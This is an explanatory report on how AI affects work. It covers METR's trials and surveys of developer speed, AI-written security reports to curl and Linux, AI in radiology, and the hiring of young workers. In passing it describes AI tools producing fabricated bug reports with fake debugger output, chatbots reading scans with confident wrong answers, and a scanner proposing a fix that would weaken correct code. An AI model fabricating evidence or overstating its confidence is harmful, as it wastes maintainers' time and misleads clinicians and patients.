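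An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, 100 hours in total. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so the work takes 80 hours with AI, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven would take 70 hours without AI and 65 with it, and the trial would measure a saving of only about 7%.

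The bias can even make a speedup look like a slowdown. If AI also added an hour to each of the other six tasks, the ten tasks would take 86 hours, still a saving of 14%. But the seven that the developer submitted would take 71 hours with AI and 70 without. The coin toss cannot correct this, because it only divides up the tasks that developers submit.

METR therefore thinks the repeat probably understated how much AI helped. It also thinks the bias is limited, since most developers and most tasks were probably unaffected. Other faults in the repeat are harder to correct for. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. Some produced work of different quality with and without AI. One did not finish any of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

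The developers' reluctance to work without AI is weaker evidence of a speedup than it seems. In early 2025 they also believed AI was saving them time, and they were wrong. People may refuse to give up a tool because it makes work easier or more pleasant. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" about how much.

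METR is considering several other designs. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. METR could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from choosing them but make the work less realistic. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have no reason to withhold a particular task, but even more of AI's keenest users might refuse to join.

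### Later evidence about speed

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers, how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes some unimportant jobs very quick. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive data display that would once have taken days but adds little to the project.

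METR doubts that the true gains are this large. Its own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest increases in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the programmers in METR's trial. The respondents were different people doing different work, but the survey does not rule out that they overestimated AI's help as those programmers had.

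METR also tests what AI can do by itself. Its main measure, introduced by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is the time a skilled person would need, though the model may take only minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do each task, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

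The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, during METR's first trial. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added tasks that take people far longer, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. On the original tasks, horizons had doubled about every four months, or grown eightfold a year. The rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that different assumptions changed the doubling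 time by less than 10%, while a consistent error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI could do eight hours of work for the developers in the trial. METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can mark most of them, and the people it times are new to them. Someone with five years on a project might do in an hour what takes a newcomer a day. Models also do worse when people judge the whole result. In the November tests, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rated the newer models "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

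Companies' figures for their own work show a similar gap. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how agents performed on research inside the company. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the length of task that models complete 80% of the time to compare such data with estimates based on METR's horizons. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

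Even so, AI appears to be speeding up research at some companies. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

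Developers who use AI write much more code but do not release as much new software, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found one reason in records from 718 firms that had adopted AI at different times. Coding became more productive, but somebody still had to check the code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Better models might write code that needs less checking, so this is also partly a performance problem.

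Something similar happened in a trial outside software, in which Anthropic gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code and followed them for six months alongside a control group. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that those given access started 14% more projects that used data than the control group, but did not submit or post more papers. Anthropic recruited only people who had not yet adopted coding agents, so no one had to give them up. But the control group could still use AI. For example, 25% of them used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code, so the trial compared more AI use with less. Six months may also be too short for a new project to become a paper.

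### Programmers' jobs and pay

In July 2025, a randomised trial by METR provided evidence that AI slows experienced programmers down. By the following February, METR thought this claim was probably out of date. The 19% slowdown is still good evidence about Cursor and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on large, familiar projects in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about agents that can finish much longer tasks alone. Objections to AI's performance can become outdated this quickly because the tools change, and people can find this out by testing the new ones.

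Neither trial shows what will happen to programmers' jobs. If AI cut the time for each task by 20%, a company could do the same work with eight programmers instead of ten, or keep all ten and produce 25% more. Its choice would depend on how much more software its customers wanted and whether reviewers could keep up. Pay could rise because each programmer produces more, or fall because more people can do the work. METR measured none of this, since it paid developers by the hour to work on projects they already contributed to.

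Programmers could lose work even if AI slowed them down, because employers may stop hiring based on what they expect AI to do. In 2025, even the experts expected it to save nearly 40% of the time on the trial's tasks. Fortune linked the first trial to a claim by LinkedIn's Aneesh Raman that AI was beginning to erode entry-level jobs. The trial could not test that claim, because all 16 developers were experienced and only employment records can show whether companies are hiring fewer young programmers.

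## AI-written bug reports at the curl project

A company that adopts coding agents can pay people to check the extra code. Volunteers who maintain free software usually have no such budget, and they now receive large numbers of AI-written reports about security flaws. At the curl project, many of these reports were nonsense in 2025. By spring 2026 most reports described real flaws, and the maintainers had more work than ever. Better models had changed their complaint from a doubt that AI works to a worry about its effects on society.

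Apps and devices use curl to send and fetch data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, has led the project for almost thirty years, and he estimates that there are 30 billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and other machines. No company owns curl. Support contracts with companies let Stenberg work on it full time, but some of the seven people on its security team may have only three hours a week to spare.

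The team looks for vulnerabilities, bugs that an attacker could exploit, for example to steal data or run code on somebody else's computer. From 2019 curl offered a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a vulnerability, which ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 the programme had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

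A real flaw in curl could expose billions of devices, and a false report can look just like a true one, so the team has to read every report. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes the process. Several people first work out whether the problem exists and affects security, which can take hours or days. If it is a vulnerability, they decide how serious it is, write a fix and find which versions of curl contain the flaw. They then publish a description with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.

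### False reports in 2025

AI let people write a convincing report without having found anything. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) recounts an example from a talk by Stenberg. In May 2025, somebody claimed to have found a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But curl did not contain the supposedly faulty function, and the debugger output was fake. In a post that month, quoted by Willison (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl had not received "a single valid security report done with AI help".

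By early July, about 20% of the year's reports were obvious "AI slop", Stenberg's term for worthless AI output. Only about 5% had identified a real vulnerability, compared with roughly one in six before AI. Stenberg estimated that every report took up three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, which comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week.

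He tried several remedies. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Mocking bad reports in public helped a little. He also considered charging a fee and refunding it for good reports, but thought this would be hostile for a project meant to be open to everyone.

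In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). Stenberg ended the bounty at the end of that month, hoping people would stop sending poor reports if they could not win money. He also moved reporting from HackerOne, a website that handles bounty programmes, to GitHub, where curl's developers share their code.

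The curl project received only eight reports in February, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 27 February 2026. But GitHub's reporting system did not suit the team, and when curl returned to HackerOne, new reports arrived immediately. The change of website may therefore have contributed as much to the drop in reports as the end of the rewards did.

### Better reports in 2026

The reports improved after curl returned to HackerOne. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, and most were very good. The share that described real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, at or above its 2024 level. Over the year to November, another 43% or so described ordinary bugs, so more than half of the reports identified something that needed fixing.

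The number of reports also kept rising, as Stenberg's posts and emails show:

| Period | Reports received | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% were vulnerabilities |
| February 2026 | 8 in the month | One vulnerability |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% were vulnerabilities |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | 12 vulnerabilities awaiting the next release |
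| One week in October 2026 | About 10 a day | 13 vulnerabilities awaiting the next release |

The increase in good reports to curl more likely came from better AI tools than from the end of the bounty. Ending the bounty may have driven away some people who were only after money, but that cannot explain the increase. Stenberg expected curl to publish about 50 vulnerabilities in 2026 if the trend continued. By mid-November the team had confirmed 81.

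In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. The team then accepted no vulnerability reports during July, except from customers with support contracts, a break Stenberg announced as the *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Stenberg wrote afterwards that the maintainers felt relief within days and could again work on features they had neglected. But reports to the other projects' security teams he belonged to had barely slowed.

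The relief did not last, and after the October week with about ten reports a day, curl began to handle all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. This gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, a risk Stenberg accepted because these flaws are not severe. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg also described a steep rise in code changes written with AI, some from people who did not seem to understand what they were submitting. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time.

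### The Linux kernel and other projects

When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had noticed the same trend, people from more than two dozen said yes, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The poll was informal, and projects without the problem had less reason to reply. The kernel's figures are better evidence. Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer, said that its security list used to receive two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week, mostly because of slop, and then to five to ten a day in early 2026. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that most of the new reports were correct and that the team had to bring in more maintainers.

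Tarreau was also seeing duplicates every day, because different people were running similar tools on the same code. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of these duplicates, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Reporters could not see what others had already submitted to the private list. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* explains that the kernel's rules now treat bugs found with AI as public, since anybody with the same tool can find them.

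Some projects still receive slop. In an October survey by the Linux Foundation, large projects suffered most from it, and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). In November a reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory-management code stepped down because of the time wasted on poor AI-written changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. Some projects may therefore have to deal with accurate security reports and bad code submissions at the same time.

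### Cheap to write, slow to check

Before AI, finding a possible flaw took skill and patience, and that effort limited how many reports a project received. AI has removed most of the effort for reporters, but maintainers still have to understand each claim and decide what to do about it.

Reviewing an AI's findings can cost far more than producing them. A talk by Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, includes a calculation by Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a company's 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent 30 minutes on each, the review would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting any fixes. The 30 minutes is an assumption, but even at one minute per finding, the review would cost more than ten times as much as the scan.

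Accurate reports can take longer to deal with than false ones because they need a fix, a severity rating and often a public description, while the team can close a false report once somebody has shown it is wrong. Some people have urged Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replies that this would leave users exposed to flaws the team knows are real.

Stenberg's lowest estimate in 2025 was that each report takes three people half an hour. Even at that rate, ten reports a day would take 105 hours a week, which seven people who mostly have other work cannot keep up for long. This use of AI depletes the maintainers' time, but the person who runs a scan bears none of the burden of checking, and companies that use curl get a safer program whether or not they contribute. Maintainers can take a month off, as curl's did, or leave altogether, as volunteers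 have left some question-and-answer websites. If they leave, people will still find flaws with AI, but fewer flaws will be fixed before attackers use them.

### What curl has gained

The flaws in these reports were already in the software, and criminals can use the same tools to look for them, so fixing them makes users safer. By May 2026, AI tools run by the project or by researchers working with it had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. Aisle, a company whose engineers check curl with AI, has found 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. According to Stenberg, these tools can notice when code does not do what its comment describes, or when curl makes a wrong assumption about another program it relies on. Ordinary code analysers miss such mistakes.

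Most of the flaws are minor, but one was among the worst in curl for years. In September a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's OSS Scanner, found that a malicious server could in principle run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The attack would be very difficult to carry out, but the team released its next version early to fix the flaw. That release, in October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Stenberg had dismissed the excitement about Anthropic's model Mythos as mostly marketing in May, after a scan with it found a single minor vulnerability.

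The number of reports may also fall as the old bugs run out. Stenberg expects the reports to slow eventually, though developers introduce new bugs as they change the code. In November Torvalds saw signs that the surge of AI-prompted changes to Linux had peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

### Could AI or money relieve the reviewers?

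AI that can find bugs might also sort the reports and write the fixes, and it already does some of this. AI tools review proposed changes to curl alongside people, and catch mistakes before they reach users. In one part of the Linux kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Stenberg said in February that AI's fixes for curl were never good. By November some were almost exactly what the team needed, though more often a person had to work out the fix.

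AI is worse at judging whether a bug matters. On 5 November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, which the team spent days assessing (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The last report described a flaw in code that was correct, and applying its proposed fix without reading it would have introduced that flaw and made the code less secure. Some of the disagreement between OSS Scanner and the team arose because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

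A better model could therefore add to the strain on the team by finding more bugs, or reduce it by reliably dismissing trivial reports and writing correct fixes. At curl, the first effect was larger in 2026. The second could become larger, but only if maintainers trust a model's judgement enough to stop checking it, and a mistake could affect billions of devices.

Companies that depend on curl could also pay for more people to maintain it. Stenberg has asked them to, and support contracts already pay for his own time. But few companies have a reason to go first, because they get every fix for free. Apple has included curl in its operating systems since 2001 and, according to Stenberg, has never sponsored the project or bought support. The July break gave companies another reason to pay, since customers with contracts could still report problems, but no new customers signed up. Stenberg's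 explanation is that commercial users were not worried, though a month is also a short time to arrange a contract.

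## The 2016 forecast that AI would replace radiologists

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, have become busier as AI has improved. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expected AI to replace them. At a Toronto conference in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, which have now passed.

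The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnosis of images from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton knew the subject of the prediction well, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order and what regulators allow, and he had no special knowledge of these.

### How well AI reads scans

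AI soon beat radiologists at some narrow tasks. CheXNet, a model from 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But most such models look for a single finding in a single type of image. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* describes a demonstration in which an AI system spotted a fracture in one forearm bone but missed one an inch away in the other bone, because it had not been trained on that bone. Accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's scans. Some models still do well on outside data. In October 2026, Hall's *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* reported an AUC of 89% on such data for a model that detects prostate cancer.

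General-purpose models can attempt any image, and they have improved quickly. Researchers in India test them on Radiology's Last Exam, a set of difficult cases. In September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, and the best model diagnosed about 30%. Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%, above trainee radiologists' 45%, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

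On a revised 200-case version in 2026, the same model was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. The revised test also scores confidence. A confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right answer earns, and "I don't know" loses nothing. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Newer models have come out since, so the gap may already be smaller. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading models 32 hard cases from real patients and found that the models tended to stop reading an image after finding one problem.

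Hinton's prediction was therefore wrong at five years. At ten years, it is close to true if AI is judged only by the share of hard cases it diagnoses correctly, but not if it is also judged by how well it identifies cases it should leave to someone else.

Tests like these can also mislead, because doctors behave differently in a clinic. In 1998, American regulators approved software to help read mammograms after it had done well in trials, and by 2010 clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Newer AI has done much better in practice. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, AI screened one group's mammograms first, and a second radiologist read only those it flagged as suspicious. Wachter reports that this group's radiologists found 20% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings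 than those working without AI.

### Jobs, pay and Hinton's correction

The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR). An economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the growth at about 10% over the past ten years. Hospitals and clinics want more radiologists. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. By another estimate, cited by Works in Progress, pay has risen 48% since 2015, though American consumer prices also rose by about a third in that time.

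Official forecasters expect employment in radiology to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). The ACR projects that by 2055 the number of radiologists will grow by about 21% and the number of scans by 17% to 25%, depending on the type of scan. This projection assumes that radiologists keep leaving at recent rates and that training places stay constant, so it is little help in judging what would happen if AI read most scans.

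Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have done harm. After medical school and a year of general medicine, radiology training takes at least four more years. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, about six years' worth of new radiologists would be missing by now. At roughly 1,000 a year, that is about 6,000 people in a country that had about 37,500 radiologists, according to WFTV.

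Hinton has since told the *New York Times* in an email that he spoke too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). In an interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said he had not realised that cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who did not much like people and spent all his time reading scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he does not know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

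A forecaster who admits only to bad timing can keep postponing the date. According to a trainee radiologist writing in The New Republic, Hinton predicted in 2023 that AI would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. That forecast at least sets a new deadline, between 2033 and 2038.

### Why better AI did not reduce employment

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so a radiologist who reads faster still has other work to do. Radiologists whom researchers followed in three hospitals in 2012 spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. A reader of the Works in Progress article pointed out that this average includes teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't do, so the share spent interpreting images is higher for those who mainly read scans.

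AI has also saved less reading time than its test scores suggest. At the Mayo Clinic, a tool that measures kidneys saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination. But Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to identify the false detections. Only about 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). Most of the job growth since 2016 therefore happened while AI was doing little of radiologists' work.

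Meanwhile, demand for scans grew, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Much of this increase would have happened without AI, since the population is ageing and older people have at least twice as many scans as younger people. Busy emergency doctors also order scans instead of examining patients fully, partly because they fear lawsuits.

Faster reading can increase demand, as Hinton now says. The best evidence comes from hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. Within a year of switching, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital were 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Results came back sooner, so doctors found more uses for scans. The number of scans per insured American rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008, and Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs to the change.

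Finally, American rules and contracts require a doctor. Of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration has approved, 1,041 are for radiology, but most of those only assist a doctor who reads the scan and signs the report. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, because one fault could harm thousands of patients.

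A better model would not change these rules by itself, but regulators and insurers might relax them in response. They have already accepted one exception, IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor reading them. It rejects poor images, and its maker pays for harm caused by its mistakes if the clinic has followed the instructions. Companies are also working on AI that drafts a radiologist's whole report. Aidoc has studied its version on more than 20,000 cases, but the product was still investigational in November, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

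### When would employment fall?

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose reading scans is 40% of radiologists' work, and AI cuts reading time by a fifth. A fifth of 40% is 8%, so each scan needs 8% less labour. If the number of scans rises by 25%, hospitals need 1.25 × 0.92 = 1.15 times as many radiologists, an increase of 15%. This assumes that the other 60% of the work grows in line with the number of scans. Different numbers give different results:

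| Reading as a share of work | Cut in reading time | Growth in scans | Change in radiologists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 25% | +15% |
| 40% | 20% | None | −8% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% | None |
| 40% | 75% | 25% | −12.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 25% | −25% |

If reading is 40% of radiologists' work and scans grow by 25%, employment falls if AI cuts reading time by more than half. If AI did all the reading, scans would have to grow by two-thirds to keep the same number of radiologists employed. The 44% cut in readings in the Swedish trial is close to half, but Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. American clinics usually have one, so they have fewer readings to cut.

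Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, expects that hospitals will eventually need fewer radiologists, or the same number for far more scans, though he thinks this will take several decades. Steady employment so far does not rule out a later fall, although the example doesn't show when one might come. Improvements in AI now help radiologists keep up with growing demand, but could reduce the number of radiologists if those improvements continued after demand stopped growing.

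### Did the forecast put students off?

Some people blame Hinton for the shortage of radiologists. Wachter writes that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training places in 2020, because students thought the career too risky, and that the number choosing it had nearly doubled by 2024. Wachter offers no evidence about the students' reasons, though the timing fits. The decline also began before Hinton spoke in 2016, since the share of American medical students applying to radiology had already reached a 25-year low of 3.8% by 2015, according to Marit Health's *Radiology shortage AI was supposed to prevent*.

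Surveys provide more direct evidence. Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* describes one in which a sixth of American students said worries about AI had stopped them from making radiology their first choice. A Canadian survey found a similar share, 16%, but according to *Growing student interest in radiology amidst AI fears*, American data on where graduates actually trained did not match that figure. RT Medical reports that in a newer survey of 401 Canadian students and trainees, only 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty, while 57% reported a slight or moderate influence.

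These surveys suggest that fear of AI put some students off radiology, but they don't show how much of that fear came from Hinton's remark. They also don't show that the country ended up with fewer radiologists, since other applicants may have taken the training places instead. Even a student who turned away in 2017 would not have started work as a radiologist until about 2022, so the forecast can explain at most a small part of today's shortage.

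### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor gave a general account of such delays in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy as electricity did, over decades. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products with them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve quickly while adoption remains slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms.

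Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the number of users overstates adoption. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Radiology supports their argument, but general-purpose agents may spread faster than hospital software. Many of the delays in radiology come from how developers build and sell the tools. A hospital needs a different model for each finding and has to test each one on its own scans, and the developer needs new approval after retraining a model. An office worker can start using an agent the same day, and gets a better one when the company updates it. Many programmers came to depend on AI so quickly that METR could not repeat its 2025 trial. The Decoder reports that even in medicine, patients now send their own scans to chatbots without waiting for a hospital to buy a tool.

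Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still matters for agents, because people can use an agent without reorganising work around it. Programmers adopted agents quickly, but somebody still had to review the code. Adoption is likely to be fastest where one person can decide to use AI and mistakes are easy to correct, and slowest where a mistake could kill someone and a professional is liable for it.

### Radiologists and other workers

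Gans compares radiologists to the canaries that miners once took underground to detect poisonous gas. If the canary was alive, the air was safe. Radiologists seemed unusually easy to replace but are thriving, and Gans takes this as a sign that AI will not displace other workers.

Radiology is too optimistic a comparison for many other jobs. AI could do part of radiologists' central task early, but demand for their work was growing and rules require a doctor's signature. Many other workers have neither protection. Facebook and Instagram now leave 94% and 98% of content moderation decisions to machines, according to Works in Progress. Hinton expects AI to replace call-centre workers, because he thinks people will not complain much more about their bills when complaining gets easier. His interviewer replied that companies say their staff now spend longer on the difficult calls that AI passes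 on, but neither Hinton nor the interviewer gave employment figures.

A growing profession can also become harder to enter. The trainee in The New Republic points out that radiologists learn by reading thousands of easy scans, the ones AI is supposed to take over. Inexperienced radiologists are also more likely than experienced ones to accept an AI's mistake. Jones (2026) argues in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that, in hospital work generally, AI may leave an occupation in place while removing the routine work that beginners learn from. Better AI would make this problem worse by leaving beginners less of that work.

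## Hiring of young workers since ChatGPT

Employers have usually given beginners the routine work. If AI can do that work, an employer can cut junior jobs and save money without dismissing anyone, by not hiring replacements when junior staff leave or are promoted.

Expectations about the size of the effect differ widely. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, called this forecast "audacious". Other people who profit from AI disagree with it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, quote Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". They also report that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had expected more displacement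 by now than has happened.

### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed evidence about young workers comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs the payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. The Stanford study was first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It follows firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

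The researchers ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Their main ranking comes from earlier research, in which GPT-4 rated the tasks listed in O*NET, a database of what each occupation involves. They divided the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Software developers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists rank high, while construction workers and cleaners rank low. The ranking doesn't show whether a particular employer uses AI.

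Brynjolfsson and colleagues report six facts:

1. AI has not displaced workers across the whole economy. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed group of occupations it grew by about 4%.
2. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in these jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
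3. The gap has widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.
4. Firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. They are not dismissing more of them, and young workers now leave these jobs less often than they did in 2022.
5. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mainly helps people do the work, employment is flat or rising.
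6. Base pay has changed little in exposed jobs compared with other jobs. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, so they could miss some changes in pay.

The 19% figure compares employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in more and less exposed occupations. From November 2022 to June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. So for every 100 young people who had an exposed job at the start, there were about 89 at the end. If exposed jobs had grown like the others, there would have been about 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

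Exposed jobs for 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 11%, and the rest of the gap with other jobs comes from growth in those jobs. Some of that growth may be a result of the decline, since a graduate who cannot find office work may take a hospital job and be counted in the comparison group instead. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of this age group in 2022, so losing 11% of those jobs cut the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other jobs offset about 4 percentage points of that loss, which left the group's total employment about 2% lower. Over the same period, employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11%.

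Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%. Those two figures and the 19% figure don't form a single trend, because the first two came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The increase from 15% to 19% was calculated with the same method throughout.

That increase took eleven months. If the gap kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, when Amodei's five years end. The comparison is rough because people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are not the same group as everyone in an entry-level white-collar job, and because AI may not have caused the whole gap. Even so, the effect would have to speed up for Amodei's forecast to come true, which is possible because models are improving quickly.

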